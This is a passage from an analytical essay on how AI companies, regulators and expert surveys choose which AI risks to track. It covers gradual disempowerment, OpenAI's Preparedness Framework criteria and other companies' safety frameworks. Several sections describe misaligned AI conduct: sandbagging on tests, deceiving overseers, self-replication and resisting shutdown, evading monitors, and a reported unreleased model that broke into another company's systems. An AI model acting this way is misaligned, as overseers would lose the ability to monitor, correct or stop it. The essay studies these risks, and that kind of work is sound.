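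AI could also change what people regard as harm. Kulveit argued that economists treat consumers' preferences as given, but culture largely creates them, so whoever produces most of the culture can shape what people want. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems producing that culture. A commenter on Davidson's post suggested that even if groups defending human influence paid for only 1% of AI-made content, that might be enough to hold people's attention, because extra spending may add little once content is already as engaging as it can be.

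### Whether people would still have the power to act

Davidson's main reason for confidence is that some people would keep money and formal authority. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the humans who own capital. If the systems do earn wages, governments can tax them heavily. He can see how most people might lose power to a small elite, but he finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose theirs too.

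The replies focus on the difference between formal and real power. Kulveit pointed out that property and taxation both depend on state enforcement, so people without jobs would rely on the state more than ever. Someone who loses her savings can usually go back to work, but someone whose only income is a state payment may starve if it stops. He gave the British King as an example of formal power without real power. The tax authority collects money in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it.

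Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly and gradually. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. On this reading, the history of the monarchy looks more like a violent takeover, after which later kings gave in peacefully. This answers the example well but doesn't help Davidson much, because the kings knew what was happening and had every reason to stop it, and they still failed.

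One advantage of a slow process is that people can try to correct it more than once. Suppose each of the four conditions has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do. One attempt then has a 41% chance of success (0.8⁴), and with two independent attempts there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. But Kulveit and colleagues think the process may weaken people's ability to correct it. If strikes and protests lose their force between the attempts, and the second has only a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 47%, and most of that comes from the earlier attempt.

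Davidson also expects AI itself to help. Millions of AI systems, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person, could spend years improving alignment while disempowerment was still under way, so he doubts that AI would remain slightly misaligned for long. The systems might instead sabotage this work, which would be a takeover scenario, or they might have no motivation to help. Davidson thinks people would probably notice the lack of motivation, but he grants that the slight misalignment might persist in that case. People would also have to adopt any solution that was found. One of the paper's authors replied to Davidson that safer systems might perform much worse than unsafe ones, in which case competition would stop people from adopting them.

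### Boring apocalypses

The idea that undramatic dangers deserve more attention is older than the debate about gradual disempowerment. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argued that researchers had concentrated on single events that could kill everyone directly. Slower and less direct paths could lead to the same outcome, and the authors thought these might be more likely. They borrowed a formula from the study of disasters:

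existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an outside source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness that makes a society more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is how much the two come into contact. For AI, the hazard might be a system that seeks power, the vulnerability a government that can't manage without AI, and the exposure the number of ministries that use the system. Risk is the product of the three, so halving the hazard doesn't reduce the risk if the vulnerability doubles. Nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula can't produce a ranking, but it shows that a list of hazards leaves out vulnerability and exposure.

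Liu and colleagues give an example in which protection against one danger increases others. AI surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic. It could also help a totalitarian government identify people to arrest, and it could reveal where a rival's nuclear weapons are.

Countries may fail to deal with slow dangers as they appear. Liu and colleagues warn that preventing a spectacular risk can give policymakers a false sense of security, and that a simple technical fix gives them an excuse to avoid harder reforms. AI-driven unemployment and propaganda might also make the public so distrustful, and international cooperation so difficult, that countries respond badly to every later threat, and no single event would show them that it was time to act. The argument is weaker as a claim about likelihood, because Liu and colleagues don't estimate how often such weaknesses end in an existential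 catastrophe.

### Whether anyone can afford to go first

The strongest reply to Davidson may be that people could see the problem, dislike it, have the power to stop it and still carry on. 80,000 Hours imagines a company whose board overrules its AI and then sees the share price collapse because the AI had the better strategy. Kulveit and colleagues see the same danger for countries. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, since the more valuable the forbidden uses are, the harder companies will try to get around the rules.

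Mowshowitz argues that anyone who doubts governments can agree to pause AI development should be even more doubtful about limits on its use, because only a few companies build the most advanced systems, while every firm and household decides how to use them. He also expects a rule requiring human approval to fail in practice, because the human would be the slowest part of the process, would know that the AI's judgment was better, and would risk being replaced for arguing.

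Davidson thinks coordination would be fairly easy because so few states and companies matter. He describes their situation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking an agreement but both do better if both keep it. Suppose two countries each get 3 points a year if both hold back and 1 point if both race, while a country that races alone gets 5. A country that breaks the agreement gains 2 points in the first year. If the other side then races too, the country that broke the agreement gets 2 points fewer every year after that than if it had kept it, so a patient country would keep its word.

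This stops working if a one-year lead wins the race for good, or if cheating is hard to detect. Davidson raises the second problem himself. To check an agreement, one country's AI might have to inspect another's training data and code, but the other country won't allow that until someone has checked the inspecting AI. He also grants that rich and powerful people might not try very hard, because they would survive many of these scenarios. One of the paper's authors imagined a leader who accepts wealth and power for the next hundred years in return for letting an AI take over afterwards.

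The argument from competition is more convincing between countries than within one. A government can require every bank to keep human managers, so that no bank loses business to a domestic rival by doing so. No authority can impose such a rule on both the United States and China.

### Whether the work can wait

80,000 Hours calls its profile of gradual disempowerment "exploratory" and is very uncertain how likely the scenarios are. It finds these scenarios hard to separate from the risk of power-seeking AI and from questions about the moral status of digital minds. It still considers the problem potentially very important and thinks some people should probably be working on it, mainly on research to understand it better.

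The profile lists four reasons someone might give the problem a low priority: advanced AI may help people solve it by default, as Davidson expects; AI systems that aren't scheming may be very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe; there may be no good solutions; or the outcome may not be so bad. Working on the problem now is less valuable if AI will solve it anyway or if nothing can, but someone who believes nothing can solve it should be much more worried than someone who expects AI to.

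Davidson's case for waiting is good for remedies that depend on details nobody knows yet, such as how to tax AI systems that own companies, but weak for measurement. Anyone who wants to know in 2035 whether people have lost influence will need records of how much they had in 2026, and some of that evidence disappears quickly. Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to study the trend because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time.

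Several observations would help to decide who is right:

| Question | Would favour Davidson | Would favour his critics |
|---|---|---|
| Do people notice? | Voters and shareholders object when AI takes over important decisions | Satisfaction rises while fewer people can explain or overrule those decisions |
| Do they see it as harm? | Users who learn that an assistant flatters them switch to a franker one | They learn this and keep using it |
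| Can they reverse it? | An agency takes a task back from AI and performs it adequately | It tries, then gives up because no one remembers how to do the work |
| Can they afford to? | Other countries copy the first one to require human control | The first country repeals its rule after losing investment |

The first attempts to take work back from AI systems will probably be the easiest, so a few successes wouldn't prove that people could still reverse course after another twenty years of delegation. An early failure would be more informative. If a tax office can't take back its AI-run appeals process while it still employs people who used to hear appeals, it is unlikely to manage after they retire.

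## How companies and regulators choose which risks to track

The companies that build the most advanced AI models make many of the decisions about which records to keep and which tests to run, under published policies that name the dangers they test for. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It finds shared features, such as conditions for halting development, but notes that each company has its own approach to risk. A danger usually has to be named in a policy before it can delay a product, however seriously the company's researchers take it.

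### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company chooses. Version 2, from April 2025, covers only severe harm (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). OpenAI set the bar this high so that the worst dangers would get attention in proportion to their size, and its other safety work deals with smaller harms. It tracks a capability most closely when the risk meets all five of these criteria:

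- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** there is a plausible threat model in which the harm reaches the threshold.
- **Net new:** the same people could not have caused the harm on that scale or at that cost with the tools of about 2021.
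- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nothing feasible would put it right.

OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track don't include how likely the harm is. A pathway counts as plausible if someone can trace the steps that lead to the harm, whether its probability is 20% or one in a million. OpenAI considers likelihood later, when it decides whether a particular model's safeguards are good enough.

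OpenAI's criteria also work as a checklist, so a danger that fails one is excluded however well it does on the others. Suppose one pathway has a 10% chance of killing a million people, but nobody can test a model for it. Another has a 0.1% chance of killing the same number, and a good test for it exists. The first pathway's expected loss is a hundred times greater, so it would rank higher on that measure, but OpenAI would track only the second.

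Three categories of capability met the criteria in 2025. Each has a High threshold, where a model makes existing dangers significantly worse, and a Critical threshold, where it could create an unprecedented one. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well.

| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
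| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
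| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Does research better than any human scientist, or makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI also has five research categories for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. Sandbagging is doing worse on a test than the model could. Undermining safeguards includes deceiving the people or systems that oversee the model. Autonomous replication and adaptation is the model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources.

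The remaining research category is nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI moved it off the tracked list because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so the company cannot fully study the danger, and because materials such as enriched uranium are hard to get. A nuclear explosion is as severe and immediate as any harm on the list, so this decision shows that which risks a company tracks depends heavily on what it can test.

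### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and didn't track replication

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, tracked persuasion and a broad category called model autonomy. In version 2, OpenAI divided model autonomy into self-improvement, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, and tracked only self-improvement. It said the threat models for the other two were not yet mature enough. OpenAI says it will start tracking autonomous replication if the threat model for it improves.

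This reasoning is not entirely consistent, and the criteria evidently leave room for judgment. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because AI research could speed up in a way that is hard to follow and has unpredictable consequences. That is no clearer a pathway to thousands of deaths than a model copying itself across rented servers. Self-improvement is a risk factor, since the harm from faster research would come from what the resulting systems did. OpenAI still had good reasons to track it, because its staff can observe their own research speeding up and their oversight might not keep pace.

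OpenAI said it dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks because many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole and the risks don't fit its framework's definition of severe harm. It now handles these risks through rules for how its models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He agreed that persuasion needs a response from society, but not that this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. He pointed to the old Critical threshold, which described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an otherwise quite critical review, Zach Stein-Perlman agreed with removing persuasion. He worried somewhat about models that manipulate or deceive, but less about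 models that change people's opinions, which had been OpenAI's focus.

A model that reached the old Critical threshold for persuasion could do a lot of damage without changing the result of an election. It might persuade a technician to grow a pathogen or an engineer to turn off a monitoring system. OpenAI already tracks the pathways in which persuasion would be a step like this, and its definition of long-range autonomy includes tricking people when the task requires it. But the framework no longer covers persuasion as a danger to public debate.

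Version 2 also dropped "unknown unknowns", a category for dangers that nobody had identified. Mowshowitz defended the category in the same essay because it didn't require anyone to identify the threat first. Stein-Perlman replied, in effect, that the category had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. The fault-tree experiments suggest that both were partly right, since people underestimated the missing branches even when the tree included a line for "all other problems".

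### Four pathways put through the criteria

The verdicts below apply OpenAI's wording and are not the company's own. A question mark means that a reasonable person could dispute the verdict.

| Criterion | Engineered pathogen | Cyberattack | Single-system takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Pass | Pass | Pass? | Pass? |
| Measurable | Pass | Pass | Fail? | Fail |
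| Severe | Pass | Pass? | Pass | Fail? |
| Net new | Pass | Pass? | Pass | Pass |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail? |

Engineered pathogens fit the criteria very well. OpenAI tests whether a model can help at each of five stages, from having the idea to releasing the pathogen. Expert laboratories could make dangerous pathogens long before 2021, but novices could not, so the risk meets the net-new criterion, which is applied to the particular people involved.

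A cyberattack is less certain to reach the severity threshold. The 2017 NotPetya attack, often called the most damaging in history, cost an estimated total of about $10 billion. OpenAI's threshold is at least ten times higher, though an attack that shut down hospitals or a national power grid for weeks could reach it. States could already attempt such attacks in 2021, so the new risk would be that a small group, or an AI system acting alone, could attack many targets at once.

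Takeover meets the criteria of severity and irremediability more clearly than any other risk in the table, but it is hard to test for. A company can check whether a model is able to copy itself or evade a monitor, but it is harder to check what the model would do if it thought nobody could stop it. Stein-Perlman notes that a scheming model might take catastrophic actions so rarely that none happened during testing. Someone who thinks tests of ability are enough, because a model that is unable to take over won't do so, would give takeover a pass on testing too. The pathway to takeover is also disputable, since OpenAI judged the threat model for replication immature and critics reject several steps in the usual takeover story.

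Gradual disempowerment fails the measurability criterion because it depends on what millions of people and organisations do with AI. The same model could be in use in a country where citizens kept control and in one where they lost it, and no one could tell the two countries apart by testing the model.

OpenAI defines severe harm by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. Relative disempowerment could leave people healthier and richer than ever, so it could be an existential catastrophe without meeting this definition. Absolute disempowerment would easily meet it.

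Disempowerment is not instantaneous, so whether it meets the last criterion depends on whether people could reverse it. It would fail if they could, as Davidson believes, and pass if his critics are right. Either way, it would stay off the list because it is too hard to measure. Accumulative collapse would do better on severity and immediacy, since people would certainly notice the final blackout, but it would also be too hard to measure.

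### What other companies and the European Union track

OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework with informing its criteria. Meta published its framework in February 2025, about ten weeks before OpenAI's, and the two sets of criteria are very similar. Meta also required a danger to be plausible, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable, and it used "catastrophic" where OpenAI has "severe". It had no separate criterion for measurability, but it wanted scenarios it could simulate. It applied the criteria to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons. Agreement between two companies' lists is therefore weak evidence that both have found the worst dangers, because one may have borrowed the other's method.

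Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, also concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, and on AI systems that could automate research or sabotage the work of the people relying on them. Anthropic studied disempowerment in conversations with Claude as research, not as a test that a model had to pass before release.

Google DeepMind took the opposite approach to OpenAI on persuasion by announcing a threshold for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, resulting in severe additional expected harm. Because it is defined by expected harm, a model can meet it without causing a single, sudden disaster. DeepMind based the threshold on its own research into how AI manipulates people,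 which suggests that OpenAI could have tried to measure the danger too.

DeepMind expanded its protections against misaligned systems that might stop people from directing, changing or shutting them down. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked capability levels" in some areas, to catch less extreme risks sooner. OpenAI had removed its Low and Medium levels a year earlier because they did not affect its decisions. Mowshowitz thought those levels had helped people compare models and see how close each was to being dangerous.

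The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires every company that signs its safety chapter to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

The code also tells companies to look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. To count, a risk must come from the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products and services that use a model. The case for including a risk is stronger if, for example, it grows with a model's abilities or number of users, develops faster than people can respond, sets off other harms, is hard to reverse, or needs only a few people or events to trigger it.

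| Danger | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind's framework | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Covered | Named |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Covered | Named |
| Harmful manipulation | Handled elsewhere | Covered since September 2025 | Named |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Covered | Part of loss of control |
| Misaligned AI that evades control | Mostly in research categories | Covered | Named as loss of control |
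| Gradual disempowerment | Absent | Absent | Not named, but could qualify |

The EU code treats speed as a reason to track a risk, but it doesn't require a risk to be fast or to have a test that measures it. A company could therefore argue that gradual disempowerment qualifies, because it would affect the whole economy, spread through many products and be hard to reverse. But the company has to make that argument about its own products, and it has little reason to do so.

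In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its Preparedness Framework, to meet the European code and California's law. The new document lists only the four risks named in the code. Its threshold of harm is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's and close to the one in California's law.

The code brought persuasion back, at least formally. OpenAI now lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, but calls its approach exploratory and has set no danger levels for it. It thinks that monitoring use after release may work better than testing beforehand. For loss of control, it has three levels. At the middle one, a model does expert work and can reliably evade monitoring, including of its written reasoning. At the highest, it can acquire resources while people actively try to stop it. OpenAI describes these levels as exploratory too, except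 for self-improvement.

A regulator can make a company list a danger, but that doesn't create a test for it. The three levels still improve on the Preparedness Framework because they describe abilities that a takeover would need and that someone could try to test for, but nothing comparable exists for manipulation.

### The 2026 rewrite

When OpenAI published version 2 of its framework, it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework again before it had one. In August 2026, apparently before any such update, OpenAI found that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached Critical for cybersecurity. By then, another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

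Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) used milder wording, saying that the company "will evolve" the framework and needed a broader approach than the current one.

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra*, still under the existing framework. OpenAI appears not to have released a third version of it by 18 November, when it described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). As far as the company has announced, the five criteria of April 2025 still apply.

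The changes OpenAI has described so far concern how it protects itself and others from models it already considers dangerous. It isolates them more strictly, monitors more of their activity during training, and trains its most advanced ones without live internet access. It also requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for the next stage. The August post discusses neither the five criteria nor persuasion, so a new version might be much stricter about cyberattacks and misaligned models without changing how it treats slow pathways.

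If OpenAI revises the list, long-range autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act for long periods without direction, is an obvious candidate to start tracking. In version 2, High cybersecurity capability is the only clear trigger for safeguards against a misaligned model, and those safeguards apply to large-scale use inside the company. The August post extends monitoring and alignment work to more stages of training, which makes it harder to justify leaving long-range autonomy as a matter for further research.

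It is also somewhat unclear who will do the work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### What the criteria are good for

OpenAI uses its list to decide when to hold back a model, and the criteria make sense for that purpose. Holding back a model is expensive, so executives will look for reasons to release it, and a clear test result is harder to argue with than a general worry. If a model helps novices through every stage of making a pathogen, the safety team can say which threshold it has crossed and which safeguards would be enough. But nobody can say what result would justify delaying a model because it might slowly weaken democracy, or what change to the model would then allow its release.

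A category without a test can also falsely reassure people. By Stein-Perlman's account, the "unknown unknowns" category in the 2023 framework had no effect, though it looked prudent. If a company listed gradual disempowerment and then did nothing about it, people might think someone was dealing with the problem.

A related defence is that one company can't prevent disempowerment, because customers could buy a rival's model instead. But that argument also applies to pathogens, which OpenAI tracks anyway. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if it says so publicly, believes this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. A company could make a similar promise about manipulation.

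The criticism is that money goes first to dangers that are easy to measure and quick to cause harm, and the others get what remains. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing it monitors. Nobody has shown that OpenAI would otherwise have used any of this to address manipulation or disempowerment, so "crowding out" may be too strong a term. But once a danger is tracked, it gets specialists, tests and regular reports, which make it easier to measure. Other dangers may stay hard to measure because nobody has been paid to work on measuring them.

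OpenAI's research categories partly address this criticism by giving immature threat models a way to become tracked ones. But persuasion and gradual disempowerment aren't research categories, so they have no such route in the framework.

Even the dangers OpenAI tracks can be measured only to a degree. Stein-Perlman notes that the High threshold for biology doesn't specify whether a model has to help 0.01% of novices or all of them. The cybersecurity threshold requires automation, but a model might make human attackers far more dangerous before it could replace them. When a model fails a test, that shows only that the testers couldn't get it to succeed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company didn't monitor the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model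 could do.

If measurement is this rough for cyberattacks, rough measurement alone is a poor reason to exclude manipulation. Disempowerment is different because its causes lie mostly outside the model. The criteria are a reasonable way to choose which tests should stop a release, but the resulting list is misleading if read as a ranking of the worst dangers. A pathway can be missing for reasons unrelated to its probability or, in the case of relative disempowerment, its severity.

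### Who could handle the dangers companies leave out

OpenAI argues that society has to deal with much of the problem of persuasion. Its own efforts include working on C2PA, a standard for recording where a piece of content came from, and supporting state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. These measures could help voters recognise a faked video, but would do little about a chatbot that discloses it is AI and is very good at changing their minds. Election regulators could set rules for such chatbots, but companies would have to tell them when a campaign was using a model on a large scale.

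National statistics offices are better placed than any AI company to track gradual disempowerment, because they already measure the share of national income that goes to wages and could add the measures that Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Labour ministries, tax authorities and competition regulators have powers that a company's safety team lacks, such as the power to change who gains from replacing workers. Existing regulators could form the network that Kasirzadeh recommends for accumulative collapse.

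Other pathways are harder to assign to one body. Defence ministries know most about how AI is changing the risk of war, but they also buy the systems. A government can't be the only body watching for an AI-enabled coup, since its own leaders might attempt one, and an AI company can't be trusted as the only monitor of its own conduct. Parliaments, courts and outside auditors would each need some access to information about how governments and AI companies use their most capable systems.

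Governments may also take their priorities from the companies. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release. Its detailed proposals concern cybersecurity, and it promises to say more about slowing the pace of development. The requests are sensible, but they follow the company's own list of dangers. A public institute that only tested models before release would miss disempowerment for the same reason OpenAI does.

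None of these bodies can do the work without the companies' data. Sharma and colleagues could study people's conversations with Claude because Anthropic had them, and a statistics office has nothing similar. Companies could therefore report on some dangers without making them grounds for stopping a release. OpenAI, for instance, could publish how many of its business customers let a model approve loans, dismiss staff or settle complaints without a person checking, and how that number changes each year. It wouldn't need to set a threshold, and others could decide when the number was too high.

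## What expert surveys rank highest, and why they disagree

A government that doesn't want AI companies to set its priorities can ask outside experts. In the most detailed recent survey, published by Saeri and colleagues in June 2026, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed the 24 groups of AI risk.

### How the Delphi study worked

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Anonymity makes experts less likely to defer to famous colleagues, and sharing reasons reveals when people disagree only because they read a definition differently. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

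Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Nearly half of those who named an employer worked at universities, and nine worked at companies that build the most advanced models. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 people rated AI systems that nobody can interpret, but only 34 rated environmental harm.

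For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
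| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, told experts that if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, they should rate it at the highest level that applied. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic because of its cost, even if it killed nobody.

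An expert's mean severity is calculated by multiplying each level's number by the probability the expert gave it, then adding the results. An expert who gives levels 1 to 5 probabilities of 10%, 10%, 30%, 30% and 20% has a mean severity of 3.4. The researchers then averaged these means across experts.

### The five most severe risks

These are the results if companies and governments add no new safeguards. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the chance of catastrophe, which shows how far the average might move with a different sample of experts.

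| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, and the top three are tied. The chances of catastrophe differ more, but all five intervals include 17.5%. The risks may still be unequal even though the intervals overlap, and the gap between dangerous capabilities and false information may well be real. But a funder who used this table to give dangerous capabilities more money than power centralisation would be relying on a difference that another panel could easily reverse.

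The two measures also rank the risks differently. Competitive dynamics ties for first on mean severity but comes fourth of these five on the chance of catastrophe. The rankings differ because mean severity treats each step on the scale as equally large, although each of the middle steps multiplies the financial loss by about 100.

Suppose one risk is certain to kill 10,000 people, and another has a 50% chance of killing two million and otherwise does no harm. The first has a mean severity of 4 and the second 3, but the second would kill 100 times as many people on average. For anyone who cares most about the worst outcomes, it is therefore better to rank risks by their chance of catastrophe, though the study's main ranking uses mean severity.

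### Where takeover and disempowerment fall

No single entry in the list corresponds to an AI takeover. The closest is misalignment, which the study defines as AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. Misalignment isn't among the top five for mean severity, but experts put its chance of catastrophe at about 17%, roughly the same as for competitive dynamics and higher than for false information, which is in the top five.

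Experts probably counted some of the probability of an AI takeover under "dangerous capabilities" rather than misalignment. "Dangerous capabilities" includes deception and self-copying, whether the harm comes from a criminal, an accident or a misaligned system, so an expert who expected a takeover could have counted it there, under misalignment, or under both.

Misalignment was also one of the risks on which experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. One panellist expected that by 2030 AI models would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, which would let a misaligned model carry out sustained attacks on infrastructure. Another gave less weight to extreme outcomes because they expected many limited systems, each pursuing a narrow goal such as profit. Others doubted that AI has goals at all.

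The entry closest to gradual disempowerment is "loss of human agency and autonomy". It ranked outside the top five both for severity and for how often experts named it a top concern. Assuming new safeguards, experts put its chance of catastrophe between 5% and 10%.

This is weak evidence about gradual disempowerment. The definition covers people who feel disempowered or let their minds weaken, as well as people who hand over key decisions. One panellist's reasons for a high rating included suicides linked to chatbots, which have little to do with who runs the economy. Other parts of the disempowerment argument appear under power centralisation, inequality and unemployment, and the devaluation of human effort. Saeri and colleagues cite the paper by Kulveit and colleagues when they discuss why power centralisation and inequality remained dangerous even with safeguards.

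The 2030 deadline also counts against slow pathways. One panellist still chose loss of human agency as a top concern, expecting people to neglect it and thinking that the next five years might be the only chance to prevent the worst outcomes. Davidson, who makes a case for waiting, assumes that people will still be able to prevent them later.

### What experts expected safeguards to achieve

Experts also rated each risk assuming that companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce it. Mean severity fell for all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The table shows the chance of catastrophe for the risks that have published figures in both cases. The last column is calculated from the other two and rounded to the nearest 5%.

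| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 45% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 40% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 45% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 60% |

With safeguards, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) join dangerous capabilities, weapons and power centralisation as the only risks above 10%. A company can test a model for dangerous capabilities and weapons, but the other three risks depend mostly on energy, markets and politics. Someone who expects governments to act sensibly should worry relatively more about those three than someone who expects governments to do nothing.

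The last column can't be read as a measure of tractability, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which safeguards would work or what they would cost. They kept the description of the safeguards short because they thought a specific figure, such as a percentage of national income, would mean little even to experts. One person may have imagined a few safety tests and another a treaty. Estimates for the larger risks also had more room to drop. One panellist noticed that their own estimates dropped by about five percentage points and wondered how much of that was just a preference for round numbers.

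The 60% reduction for competitive dynamics is the hardest figure to interpret. Much of the danger of a race is that competitors skip sensible precautions, and experts who assume that everyone takes them leave that danger out. The figure may mean only that a race would do less damage if competitors took those precautions.

### Severity and concern

Experts in every specialism also chose the three risks that most concerned them over the next five years. They chose weapons and cyberattacks most often (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (both 21.6%). If everyone had picked three risks at random, 12.5% of experts would have chosen each one. The leading risk's share was only about twice that, and nearly three quarters of the experts left it out of their top three.

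The concern ranking partly matches the severity ranking, but overreliance on AI came eighth for concern and only twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may have stood out more, or that experts cared about something the severity scale did not measure.

The panellists' comments support the second explanation. One excluded risks that were probable but likely to be dealt with soon, such as data leaks, and chose overreliance because it develops unnoticed and would be very hard to reverse. Another chose AI welfare because treating systems that might have feelings as mere tools could become a moral catastrophe, even though the scale had no column for harm to AI systems. These experts weighed neglect, reversibility and moral values as well as the amount of harm expected by 2030.

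That makes the concern question closer to the one a donor faces, but it makes the answers harder to use. A donor can't tell whether overreliance came eighth because experts thought it was neglected, thought it was irreversible, or knew it from their own use of chatbots. The survey would have been more useful if it had asked each expert to choose a reason from a fixed list.

### Safety researchers in 2020

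An older survey directly covered routes to existential catastrophe. In August 2020 its organisers wrote to 135 researchers at organisations working on AI safety and governance, including MIRI and Open Philanthropy, and 75 replied. The respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and "other".

| Scenario | What the survey meant by it |
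|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Influence-seeking systems | Many AI systems learn to seek influence and then fail catastrophically |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue what people can measure, and humans permanently lose some influence |
| War | AI developments lead to a war between humans that would not otherwise have been catastrophic |
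| Misuse | People deliberately misuse AI outside such a war |

The median answer for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Those medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%, not 100%, because a median doesn't depend on how high the highest answers are. Every scenario was given 70% or more by at least one researcher. The averages for the five were higher, at 15% to 18%.

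The researchers favoured different scenarios, and these differences cancelled out to give averages similar to an equal split, which would be about 17% for each of the six options. Almost two thirds of the researchers gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, so the similar averages don't mean that everyone was unsure. For the superintelligence scenario, a quarter of the answers were 5% or lower, and a quarter were 20% or higher.

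The researchers' answers were, on average, between 9 and 18 percentage points from the mean. This is well below the roughly 28 points that would have resulted if they had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different answer. They had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (random guesses) to 6 (the certainty people have about a fair die).

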